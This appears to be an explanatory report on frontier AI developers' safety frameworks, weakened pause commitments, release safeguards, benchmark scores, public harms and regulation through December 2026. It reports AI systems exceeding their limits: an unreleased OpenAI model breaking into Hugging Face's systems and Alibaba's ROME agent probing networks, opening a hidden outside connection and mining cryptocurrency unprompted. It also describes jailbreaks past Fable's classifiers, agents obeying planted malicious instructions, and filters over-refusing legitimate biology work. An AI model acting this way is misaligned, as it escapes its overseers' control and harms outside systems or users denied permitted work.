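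| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI trial version to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
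| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | – | – |

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. The share falls to just under half if the 173 new commitments are included. The 75% figure shows what became of the original promises, but it does not show that the frameworks as a whole got weaker. Meta's framework grew a great deal, and Meta strengthened slightly more of its old commitments than it weakened.

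Companies were also less likely to announce weakened commitments than strengthened ones. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI introduced version 2 and advertised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. Zhu counted two strengthened commitments in that revision and 30 that OpenAI had weakened, removed or moved. One of the 30 was a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access, which OpenAI made optional. The company did not mention this change in any of the twelve items in its changelog. Google DeepMind reported that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in a revision that removed the example "2x" from its threshold for speeding up AI research.

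Companies moved some promises into documents they wrote to comply with new laws. Anthropic moved its security-audit commitments into a separate compliance framework without telling readers of the main policy where to find them. It has also withdrawn three earlier versions of that framework, so nobody outside the company can check its list of changes against the old texts.

The study's weakest point is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model did the first pass, other runs of Claude checked it, and Zhu, who knew the study's hypothesis, settled the disputed cases. Two further Claude models then coded a sample of fifty. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material. Their agreement on whether a company had announced a change was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want for even tentative conclusions. Most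 of these disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, so the lenient rate is more reliable than the strict one. Anthropic's model also helped to judge Anthropic's policy, which is a little awkward, though there is no sign that this skewed the results.

The rates also depend on how finely the text is divided. If a changelog briefly mentions a topic that contains three commitments, this method counts three partly announced changes. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has made the same measurement in another industry, so it is hard to say whether these figures are unusually bad. Nor are they evidence of motive, since people who write changelogs may just describe the changes they care about.

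Anthropic has done better by publishing marked-up copies, called redlines, for five revisions of its safety framework, including every one since version 3.0. Zhu checked one redline in full and found that it marked all five material changes, including two that Anthropic's written summaries had not properly identified. But Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, in which it gave up its pause commitment.

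### What happened to the pause commitments

Anthropic wrote in its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy that its safety levels implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The company removed that language from version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

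Many of the stricter measures, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" them. As Williams and Freund describe the change, Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors did not keep up. The new policy begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons as an unconditional commitment. It also promised to report regularly on overall risk and to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguards at comparable cost.

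OpenAI's 2023 trial framework barred further development of any model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. In version 2, from April 2025, the company still promised to "halt further development" of a model that reached a Critical threshold until it had adequate safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can now judge whether safeguards are adequate based partly on what competitors do.

Google DeepMind never made as firm a promise. Stelling and colleagues scored its halting policy at no more than 25%, and the company has since softened some related commitments. In version 2.0 of its framework, it wrote that it "will" update its safety argument for a deployed model as new evidence comes in, but in version 3.0 it wrote that it "may" do so "if deemed necessary". It also stopped naming the three internal councils that oversaw these decisions and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function".

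Meta was blunter in its 2025 framework, writing that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. According to Axios, the reviewers for the July 2026 safety index nevertheless listed Meta with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that had weakened or eliminated earlier pause commitments. If they are right, Meta weakened or eliminated its commitment in a revision that strengthened more promises than it weakened, so counting the changes reveals little about the most important one.

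### Moved goalposts, or honest ones?

The reviewers called these changes "moving the goalposts" and said they had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says the frameworks have "weak teeth" and recommends that Anthropic reverse changes it made in version 3.0. The charge is serious because if a company can rewrite a threshold when it gets close to reaching it, the threshold is only a forecast of what the company will do, and nobody can rely on it.

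Anthropic's defenders reply that the promise was never as binding as people thought. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. He concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast". A LessWrong commenter on the post quoted an earlier description of such commitments that included "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development", and thought it would be odd to read this as excluding cases where other companies carried on.

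Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone may not make anyone safer. If it paused and others did not, less careful developers would take the lead, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It adds that the old policy gave it a bad incentive to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger enormous costs or a pause.

To see what the first argument depends on, suppose (the numbers are invented) that four developers each run an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 7.8%. If the most careful developer stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to about 5.9%. But that benefit disappears if the other three developers' risk rises to 2.7% each, either because they become more reckless or because they lack safety methods the careful developer would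 have invented. Anthropic's case therefore holds only if its presence makes rivals noticeably safer, and it has offered reasons for believing this but no measurement.

Williams and Freund were hostile to version 3.0 at first but later changed their minds. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they would rather the company admit this than make a promise it would break. They also value the new risk reports, which cover models used inside the company as well as public ones. But they think a pause would have been a credible warning that could have pushed governments to act, and that a report of high risk will not have the same effect if the company carries on. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

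*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a later post in which OpenAI also argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and proposes rules for all developers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that control over a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

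### When companies reached their own thresholds

OpenAI's promise faced its first serious test on 7 August 2026, when the company determined that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company then paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and many other research jobs stayed paused until they met stricter security rules.

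This is roughly what the framework required, since a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. So a leading developer can stop some of its work for weeks and stay at the front. This weakens the claim that pausing alone is always futile, but it is much less informative about a six-month pause.

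The episode is also less reassuring than it looks, because the break-in came before the pause and OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and testing in which models used tools. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had begun rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds imagined mostly in 2023. In November OpenAI published more specific safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company trains models without an internet connection and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An auditor with access could test that figure, but could not test a phrase like "sufficiently minimize" in the same way.

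Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 fell short of its own threshold for automated AI research, though it called that assessment uncertain. On 10 November, the day after releasing the model, the company told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

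However, crossing the threshold no longer carried the same obligations. Under version 2.2, crossing even a lower threshold for automated research would have required Anthropic to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 required it only to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets that the company says are not hard commitments. The new policy may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit that it had crossed the threshold, as the company predicted, but partly because the admission now obliges it to do much less.

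Anthropic has met at least one of the roadmap's goals. In February 2026 it set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for building an internal method of finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run on its biological-weapons filters between April and September. The goal was specific and had a deadline, so it was far easier to check than most of what the frameworks contain, although Anthropic did the checking itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company next intends to produce a policy on how fast AI development should go, alongside its rules for individual models.

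## How do release decisions and safeguards differ, and what harm has followed?

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations it had vetted, and released the same model with strong filters, as Claude Fable 5, to everyone. DeepSeek lets anyone download its V4 model and run it privately. The form of release determines what a company can do about misuse afterwards. It explains less about the harm recorded by June 2026. Most of that harm involved ordinary chatbots and image generators, some of them from companies with relatively good safety grades.

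### Vetted access and general access

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Everyone else had to wait until the company had better safeguards. As an example of the danger, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

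Fable 5 followed on 9 June. Its most important safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. At launch, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered any request that a classifier flagged, and the user was told about the switch. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

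Before the launch, participants in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Another outside tester sent Fable single requests for help with cyberattacks, some disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. These are good results, but Anthropic reported them itself, and the cyberattack test used only single requests, whereas a patient attacker would keep trying.

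The filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic set them broadly enough to catch many harmless requests, and at first Fable passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus. Even after improving the biology filters, Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model. The company also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests.

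The two-track system is still in place. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes. Axios reported in June that OpenAI also gives unrestricted access to cyber capabilities only to vetted users.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

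Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this exposed no special danger, because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the researchers had found a gap in the filter but had not reached the abilities it was meant to restrict. However, most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published its order.

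Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. Fable returned the next day, after almost three weeks.

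In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said that nearly all new releases would stop if any jailbreak justified a recall and this standard applied to every developer. No safeguard in the industry stops every jailbreak, so very few models would stay on the market. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for jailbreak severity. The draft scores how much ability a jailbreak unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two.

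Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reports that restrictions similar to the suspension later applied to OpenAI's latest Sol model.

### What survives a download

No government could have suspended DeepSeek V4 in the same way once people had downloaded it.

| After release, can the developer... | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Downloaded DeepSeek V4 |
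|---|---|---|---|
| choose who uses it? | Yes | Only by closing accounts | No |
| filter dangerous requests? | Yes, but lifts some filters for vetted users | Yes | No |
| see how people use it? | Yes, with data kept for 30 days | Yes, with data kept for 30 days | No |
| withdraw it? | Yes | Yes | No |

DeepSeek's refusal training is part of the weights, so it comes with the download. But someone with enough skill and computing power can train the refusals away, and the Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in V4, GLM-5 or Mistral Large 3. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, because an attacker would then have to teach the model what it is missing, which is harder than removing a refusal but still possible. However, leaving that material out also makes the model less useful to legitimate researchers.

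Legal limits are weaker still. Only 106 of the 500 popular open-weight models that Chae and colleagues examined had a usage policy in their model card or licence. Alibaba, for instance, has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Permissive licences, which 61.4% of the models used, grant such broad rights that they leave little room to ban dangerous uses. A licence that did ban them would still be hard to enforce, because the developer cannot see what people do with their own copies.

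Still, there is a serious case for open release. Researchers can study an open model without asking permission and reproduce each other's results, and a hospital or law firm can run one without sending confidential records to anyone. The suspension of Fable 5 added a practical argument. Customers around the world lost the product overnight because of a dispute between one company and one government, and anyone who builds an essential service on a closed model takes that risk.

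Supporters can also argue that an open model adds little danger if it trails the closed ones. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months, which gives defenders some time with stronger tools. But a lag that short also limits what restricting access can achieve. If it held for the abilities that Anthropic restricted in April, people could download a comparable model between August and November. A few months may be enough to fix many software flaws, but there is no equivalent patch for human vulnerability to a virus. The case for open release is therefore stronger for models that are good at hacking than for models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

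### Tests before or after internal use

Companies usually deploy a model internally before any of these releases. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute looked at whether outsiders had finished testing each company's flagship model before broad internal use began.

| Company and model | When external tests ended |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | After broad internal use |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Before broad internal use |
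| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not specified |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No external tests before release |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No external tests reported |

The institute's summary calls OpenAI the only company to disclose this, but its detailed evidence also lists Meta.

The timing of external testing matters because a model can have more power inside the company than it will ever have outside. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) describes models that help write the company's code, run its experiments and produce training data for later models. A misaligned or compromised model with that access could plant flaws in the code, distort safety research or corrupt its successor's training. If an external test finds the problem a month later, the company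 can still stop the public release, but that won't undo what the model has already done.

Unreleased models have already caused trouble. While Alibaba was training an agent called ROME, the model probed internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, without being instructed to do so. The company's firewall detected the activity before the researchers did. Alibaba described the incident in a research paper, and the institute's reviewers thought the company had handled it properly. The unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems caused damage outside the company. Even testing before broad internal use would be too late to prevent an incident like ROME's, which happened during training.

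OpenAI gave outsiders early versions of GPT-5.5 as well as the final candidate, so some testing began well before testing ended, which makes its order less alarming than it sounds. Staff who use a model every day may also notice faults that a three-week test misses. Meta's order is better, but how much better depends on how thorough OpenAI's early tests were, and the institute could not establish how free the testers were to publish. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has said its staff used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development, so it matters more that Anthropic has not stated the order for Opus 4.7.

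### The same tests for everyone

Several research groups run the same safety tests on models from different developers, which avoids having each company choose its own. The Future of Life Institute collected the scores from these tests in May 2026 but had none for Meta's Muse Spark.

| Model | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | TrustLLM (higher is better) | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
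|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests of qualities such as jailbreak resistance and social bias. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses 5,694 requests that would break laws or company policies. TrustLLM covers qualities including truthfulness, privacy and fairness. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, averages six tests, including one of whether a model lies under pressure.

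Mistral comes last on all four, which fits its place in the safety index. For the other companies, the scores match the index only loosely. Alibaba's Qwen has the best HELM score and Z.ai's GLM the best AIR-Bench score, although both companies got an F for risk assessment. A model can do well on AIR-Bench just by refusing many requests. GLM may have done so to some extent, because it scored only 0.46 on a HELM test that also checks whether a model answers harmless questions.

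Some of the averages are unreliable. Gemini's 0.87 on HELM leaves out a score of 0.00 on the social bias test, and including it would lower the average to 0.70, just above Mistral's. A model guessing at random on that multiple-choice test would get about a third right, so the zero probably means that Gemini gave its answers in a form the scoring software did not accept. Gemini's AIR-Bench average of 0.77 is also lower than all four of the category scores it is supposed to average, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

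Individual tests can be more informative than the averages. One of the Center for AI Safety's tests uses virology questions that experts think a model should refuse. Lower scores are better, so the score appears to be the percentage of questions the model did not refuse. Claude scored 42.3, Grok 43.9, GPT-5.5 84.0, Gemini 99.5 and DeepSeek 100. Grok therefore did about as well as Claude, and much better than two models from higher-ranked companies, on the danger that safety frameworks discuss most.

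In September 2025 the US government's CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models in the study. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The US is competing with China over AI, which could bias CAISI's findings, but the Center for AI Safety found something similar. On its test of attacks against AI agents, where lower is better, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 90.9, Claude 44.5 and GPT-5.5 41.5. Grok, an American model, scored 90.1, so the weakness isn't limited to Chinese models.

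### Harm to the public

None of these tests covers image generators, where one of the best-documented harms occurred. In January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to undress or sexualise real people in photographs. The Future of Life Institute, which compiled press reports and court cases up to 3 June, cites a count of about 6,700 such images an hour over one day. Other researchers estimated about 3 million in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 of children. The hourly rate would produce about 2.3 million in two weeks, which is reasonably close to the second estimate.

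On 4 January X's safety account warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences, which put the blame on users. On 15 January it announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Journalists then found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. In March three teenagers brought a class action alleging that xAI's image generator had used their photographs to make and distribute child sexual abuse material. The wider misuse is well established, but the claims in that suit were still allegations in June.

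OpenAI faces several lawsuits over deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide and that OpenAI deliberately removed safety protocols in the months before his death. A Texas couple allege that ChatGPT told their 19-year-old son he could safely combine two drugs, and that he died of the resulting overdose. OpenAI replied to the second suit that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the version involved has since been replaced by one with better safeguards. In both cases, a court would still have to decide whether ChatGPT caused the death and whether OpenAI was at fault.

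OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the shooting in the Canadian town, which killed eight people. The company did not tell the police about the account, reportedly against the recommendation of twelve employees. Nobody can know whether telling them would have prevented the attack. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI did not detect. OpenAI first said that the original account had not met its threshold for a credible or imminent plan. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later apologised, and the company loosened its criteria for contacting the police.

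Five of the six suits against Google also named Character.AI, a separate chatbot company founded by former Google employees. Families filed these five over suicides and other harm to young people. The companies settled them all in 2026, so no court decided who was responsible. Google says that Character.AI designed and managed its own models. In the sixth suit, Joel Gavalas alleges that Google's Gemini drove his 36-year-old son to suicide by simulating a romantic relationship. Google replied that Gemini had told the man it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

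Of these companies, only Meta has a jury finding against it in the institute's record. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. That equals 75,000 violations at the maximum penalty of $5,000 each. The verdict is about Meta's platforms and does not show that its AI chatbots harmed anyone. Court filings in the case alleged that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had approved letting minors use romantic and sexual chatbots despite staff warnings. Meta called this a selective reading of the documents, and before the trial it asked the judge to exclude any mention of chatbots.

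Anthropic's record is also mixed. Anthropic said that a group backed by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations in 2025 and broke into a few of them. It banned the accounts, notified those affected and published a report that critics said lacked technical detail. More seriously, press reports suggested that Claude, as part of a military targeting system, may have played a role in the US strike in February 2026 on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 175 people, most of them young girls. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and the military was still investigating in June. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the system had been used, but that such use would not violate the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

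### Have the more careful companies caused less harm?

The record does not show that companies with better safety grades have caused less harm. xAI received a failing grade and had a scandal that a basic restriction on its image tool could have prevented, which fits the ranking. But OpenAI, which ranks second, faces more allegations over deaths than any other company in the institute's list, while the only incident listed for Mistral, which ranks last, is a theft of its own code and data.

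Differences in user numbers probably explain much of this. Suppose chatbots lead to one lawsuit a year for every 100 million users (the figure is invented). A company with 800 million users would expect eight. A company with 5 million users and a chatbot five times as dangerous would expect only 0.25, and would have about a 78% chance of having none that year. Nobody has published comparable incident rates per user, so a small company's clean record is weak evidence that its product is safe.

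The list of known incidents also depends on who investigates them and who discloses them. American families can sue, and their lawyers can obtain internal documents, while journalists follow the largest companies most closely. Anthropic's spying case and Alibaba's runaway agent are on the list partly because the companies published them. DeepSeek left a database with more than a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone on the internet. The public learned of it only because outside researchers found it. The researchers reported that DeepSeek secured the database within about half an hour but never replied to them.

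The institute also counts incidents in its grade for current harms, so some link between good grades and few incidents is built into the index.

Everyday harm is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Testing a model on virology doesn't stop it from flattering a suicidal teenager, and a company can be good at one kind of safety and bad at the other. If a company's precautions cut its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, they could matter more than all the harm in the incident record, but most years would pass without a catastrophe either way.

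Misuse of open-weight models is especially likely to be missing from the record. When someone misuses ChatGPT or Claude, the company may have logs that investigators can demand, but DeepSeek has no record of what someone does with a modified copy of DeepSeek V4 at home.

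## Why do practices differ, and how far do laws narrow the gap?

Full safety testing takes time and money, and a rival that skips it can release sooner. Competition therefore pushes every developer to do less, but competition alone doesn't explain why Anthropic does so much more than Mistral. Developers also disagree about how dangerous their models are, and they differ in wealth, in what they sell and in which governments regulate them. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois are starting to set a minimum, mainly for what developers document and report. None of these laws specifies which dangerous-capability evaluations to run or what score should stop a release.

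### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, are about to release rival models, and each can either test fully or skip the tests. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to A and B, in that order.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B tests, company A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. A therefore gains 1 by skipping whatever B does, and so does B whatever A does. Both skip and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both tested. Neither can fix this alone, because a company that starts testing while the other still skips drops from 2 to 1. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

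A penalty for skipping can change the result. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a fine of 15 with a one-in-ten chance of payment comes to 1.5. Skipping is then worth 2.5 to A if B tests and 0.5 if B skips. Testing is still worth 3 and 1, so A now does better by testing in both cases. Any expected penalty above 1 has this effect, because a company gains 1 by skipping. Once both companies test, neither pays the fine, and both are better off than they were without the penalty.

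A company may therefore want a rule that restricts it, as long as the rule also restricts its rivals. OpenAI opposed SB 53, California's frontier AI law, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The game offers one explanation for the change. Another is that OpenAI wanted to repair its reputation, because its own models had just broken into Hugging Face.

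Other evidence also suggests that developers see themselves in this position. Several safety frameworks let a company lower its safeguards if competitors have weaker ones. The Future of Life Institute notes that when Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development in 2026, they made it conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries stopping at the same time, under terms everyone could verify. Neither company offered to stop first. Officials in Brussels have also warned that fierce competition is pushing companies to release powerful models without enough testing (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But a company that didn't want to test would also blame its competitors, so what companies say about competition is weak evidence of how much it constrains them.

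Military work is a more telling case because companies changed what they did. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all banned military uses of their models, then reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Competition could explain the change, but so could greater demand from the government. Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, which no company would do in the simple game.

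### What the game leaves out

Real companies choose again at the next release whether to test. Suppose each company tests until the other skips, then skips at every release after that. A company that skips now gains 1 immediately and loses 1 at every later release. If it values each release at a fraction *d* of the one before, its later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which equals 1 when *d* is one half. Two companies that care at least half as much about the next release as about this one could therefore keep testing without a regulator.

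This works only if each company can tell whether the other tested, and it is harder to sustain with nine companies than with two. It also fails if a company expects the current race to be decisive. A developer that thinks the first company to automate AI research will win for good has little reason to worry about later rounds.

Liability works like a fine. If skipping tests brings a 5% chance of lawsuits that would cost the company 30, the expected cost is 1.5, which is enough to make it test. Reputation can instead reward a company that tests. Suppose company A gets an extra 1.5 from testing, perhaps because its business customers ask for evidence or because its staff would leave if it stopped. Testing is then worth 4.5 or 2.5 to A, depending on what B does, while skipping is worth only 4 or 2. If B's extra benefit is just 0.2, B still skips. The market then has one careful developer and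 one careless one, which is much closer to what the rankings show. In the basic game, all companies behave equally badly, so the differences have to come from whatever makes testing worth more to some companies than to others.

### Beliefs, money and business models

A developer that doesn't believe a danger is real will see testing for it as wasteful. Mistral, whose leaders play down the risks of frontier AI, is the clearest example.

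At other companies, however, stated beliefs are a poor guide to safety practices. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity, yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. The institute also found that public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differed from their companies' commercial conduct and lobbying. The three Chinese companies in the index mostly leave extreme risk to their government. The reviewers called this "complete passivity", though a company might reasonably think such decisions belong to a government.

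A lack of money can explain only some of the gaps. A small developer could struggle to pay for a laboratory uplift trial, which needs participants, supervisors and months of work. But Meta and Alibaba are among the richest technology companies in the world, and they got a D+ and a D-. Anthropic scored higher than Google DeepMind, whose parent company is far larger. Some of the missing measures also cost very little, and Mistral could easily afford to publish a whistleblowing policy or answer a questionnaire.

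A company's business model affects both the cost of safeguards and the reward for them. A developer that sells access through its own servers can show customers its filters and logs, and it loses revenue if a scandal drives those customers away. A developer that gives away its weights cannot sell safeguards that users can remove. Four of the five lowest-ranked companies in the July 2026 index release open-weight models, which fits this explanation, but three of the four are also Chinese and the fourth is much smaller than its American rivals. There are too few companies to reliably separate the effects of business model, country and size.

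### What buyers cannot see

Suppose careful testing costs a developer $20 per customer, and customers would pay $30 more for a model they knew was well tested. Both the developer and its customers could gain if customers could recognise such a model. If they can't, the careful developer has to charge the same price as a careless one and earns $20 less on every sale.

System cards and safety frameworks are supposed to help buyers tell the difference, but developers write them and can change them. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had changed the text of a policy file but kept the same web address or version label, so people who downloaded it on different days could have read different promises.

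Zhu considers two explanations for why companies leave some changes unannounced. The staff who write a changelog may not know about changes outside their own area, in which case companies should leave strengthened and weakened promises unannounced equally often. Or a company may present itself differently from how it acts, in which case it should leave weakened promises unannounced more often than strengthened ones. Zhu's results fit the second explanation better, though they cannot show what anyone intended.

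Better information would not solve the whole problem, because most victims of a severe AI accident would never have bought the model. A hospital choosing a chatbot has good reason to pay for accurate answers, but much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger make a virus. This is the usual argument for setting minimum safety standards by law instead of relying on customers.

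### What the laws require

The table compares the main rules as of early December 2026. The American laws and the EU rules both define the most advanced models partly by the number of calculations used to train them.

| Rules | Who they cover | What developers must do | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most advanced (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | All: document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Most advanced: test the model, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
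| EU Code of Practice | Companies that choose to sign | Keep a safety framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office | None of its own; the Act's fines apply | July 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Publish a framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents to the state | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
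| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | Publish a framework; report serious incidents to the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California | Publish a framework; have an independent auditor check compliance every year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
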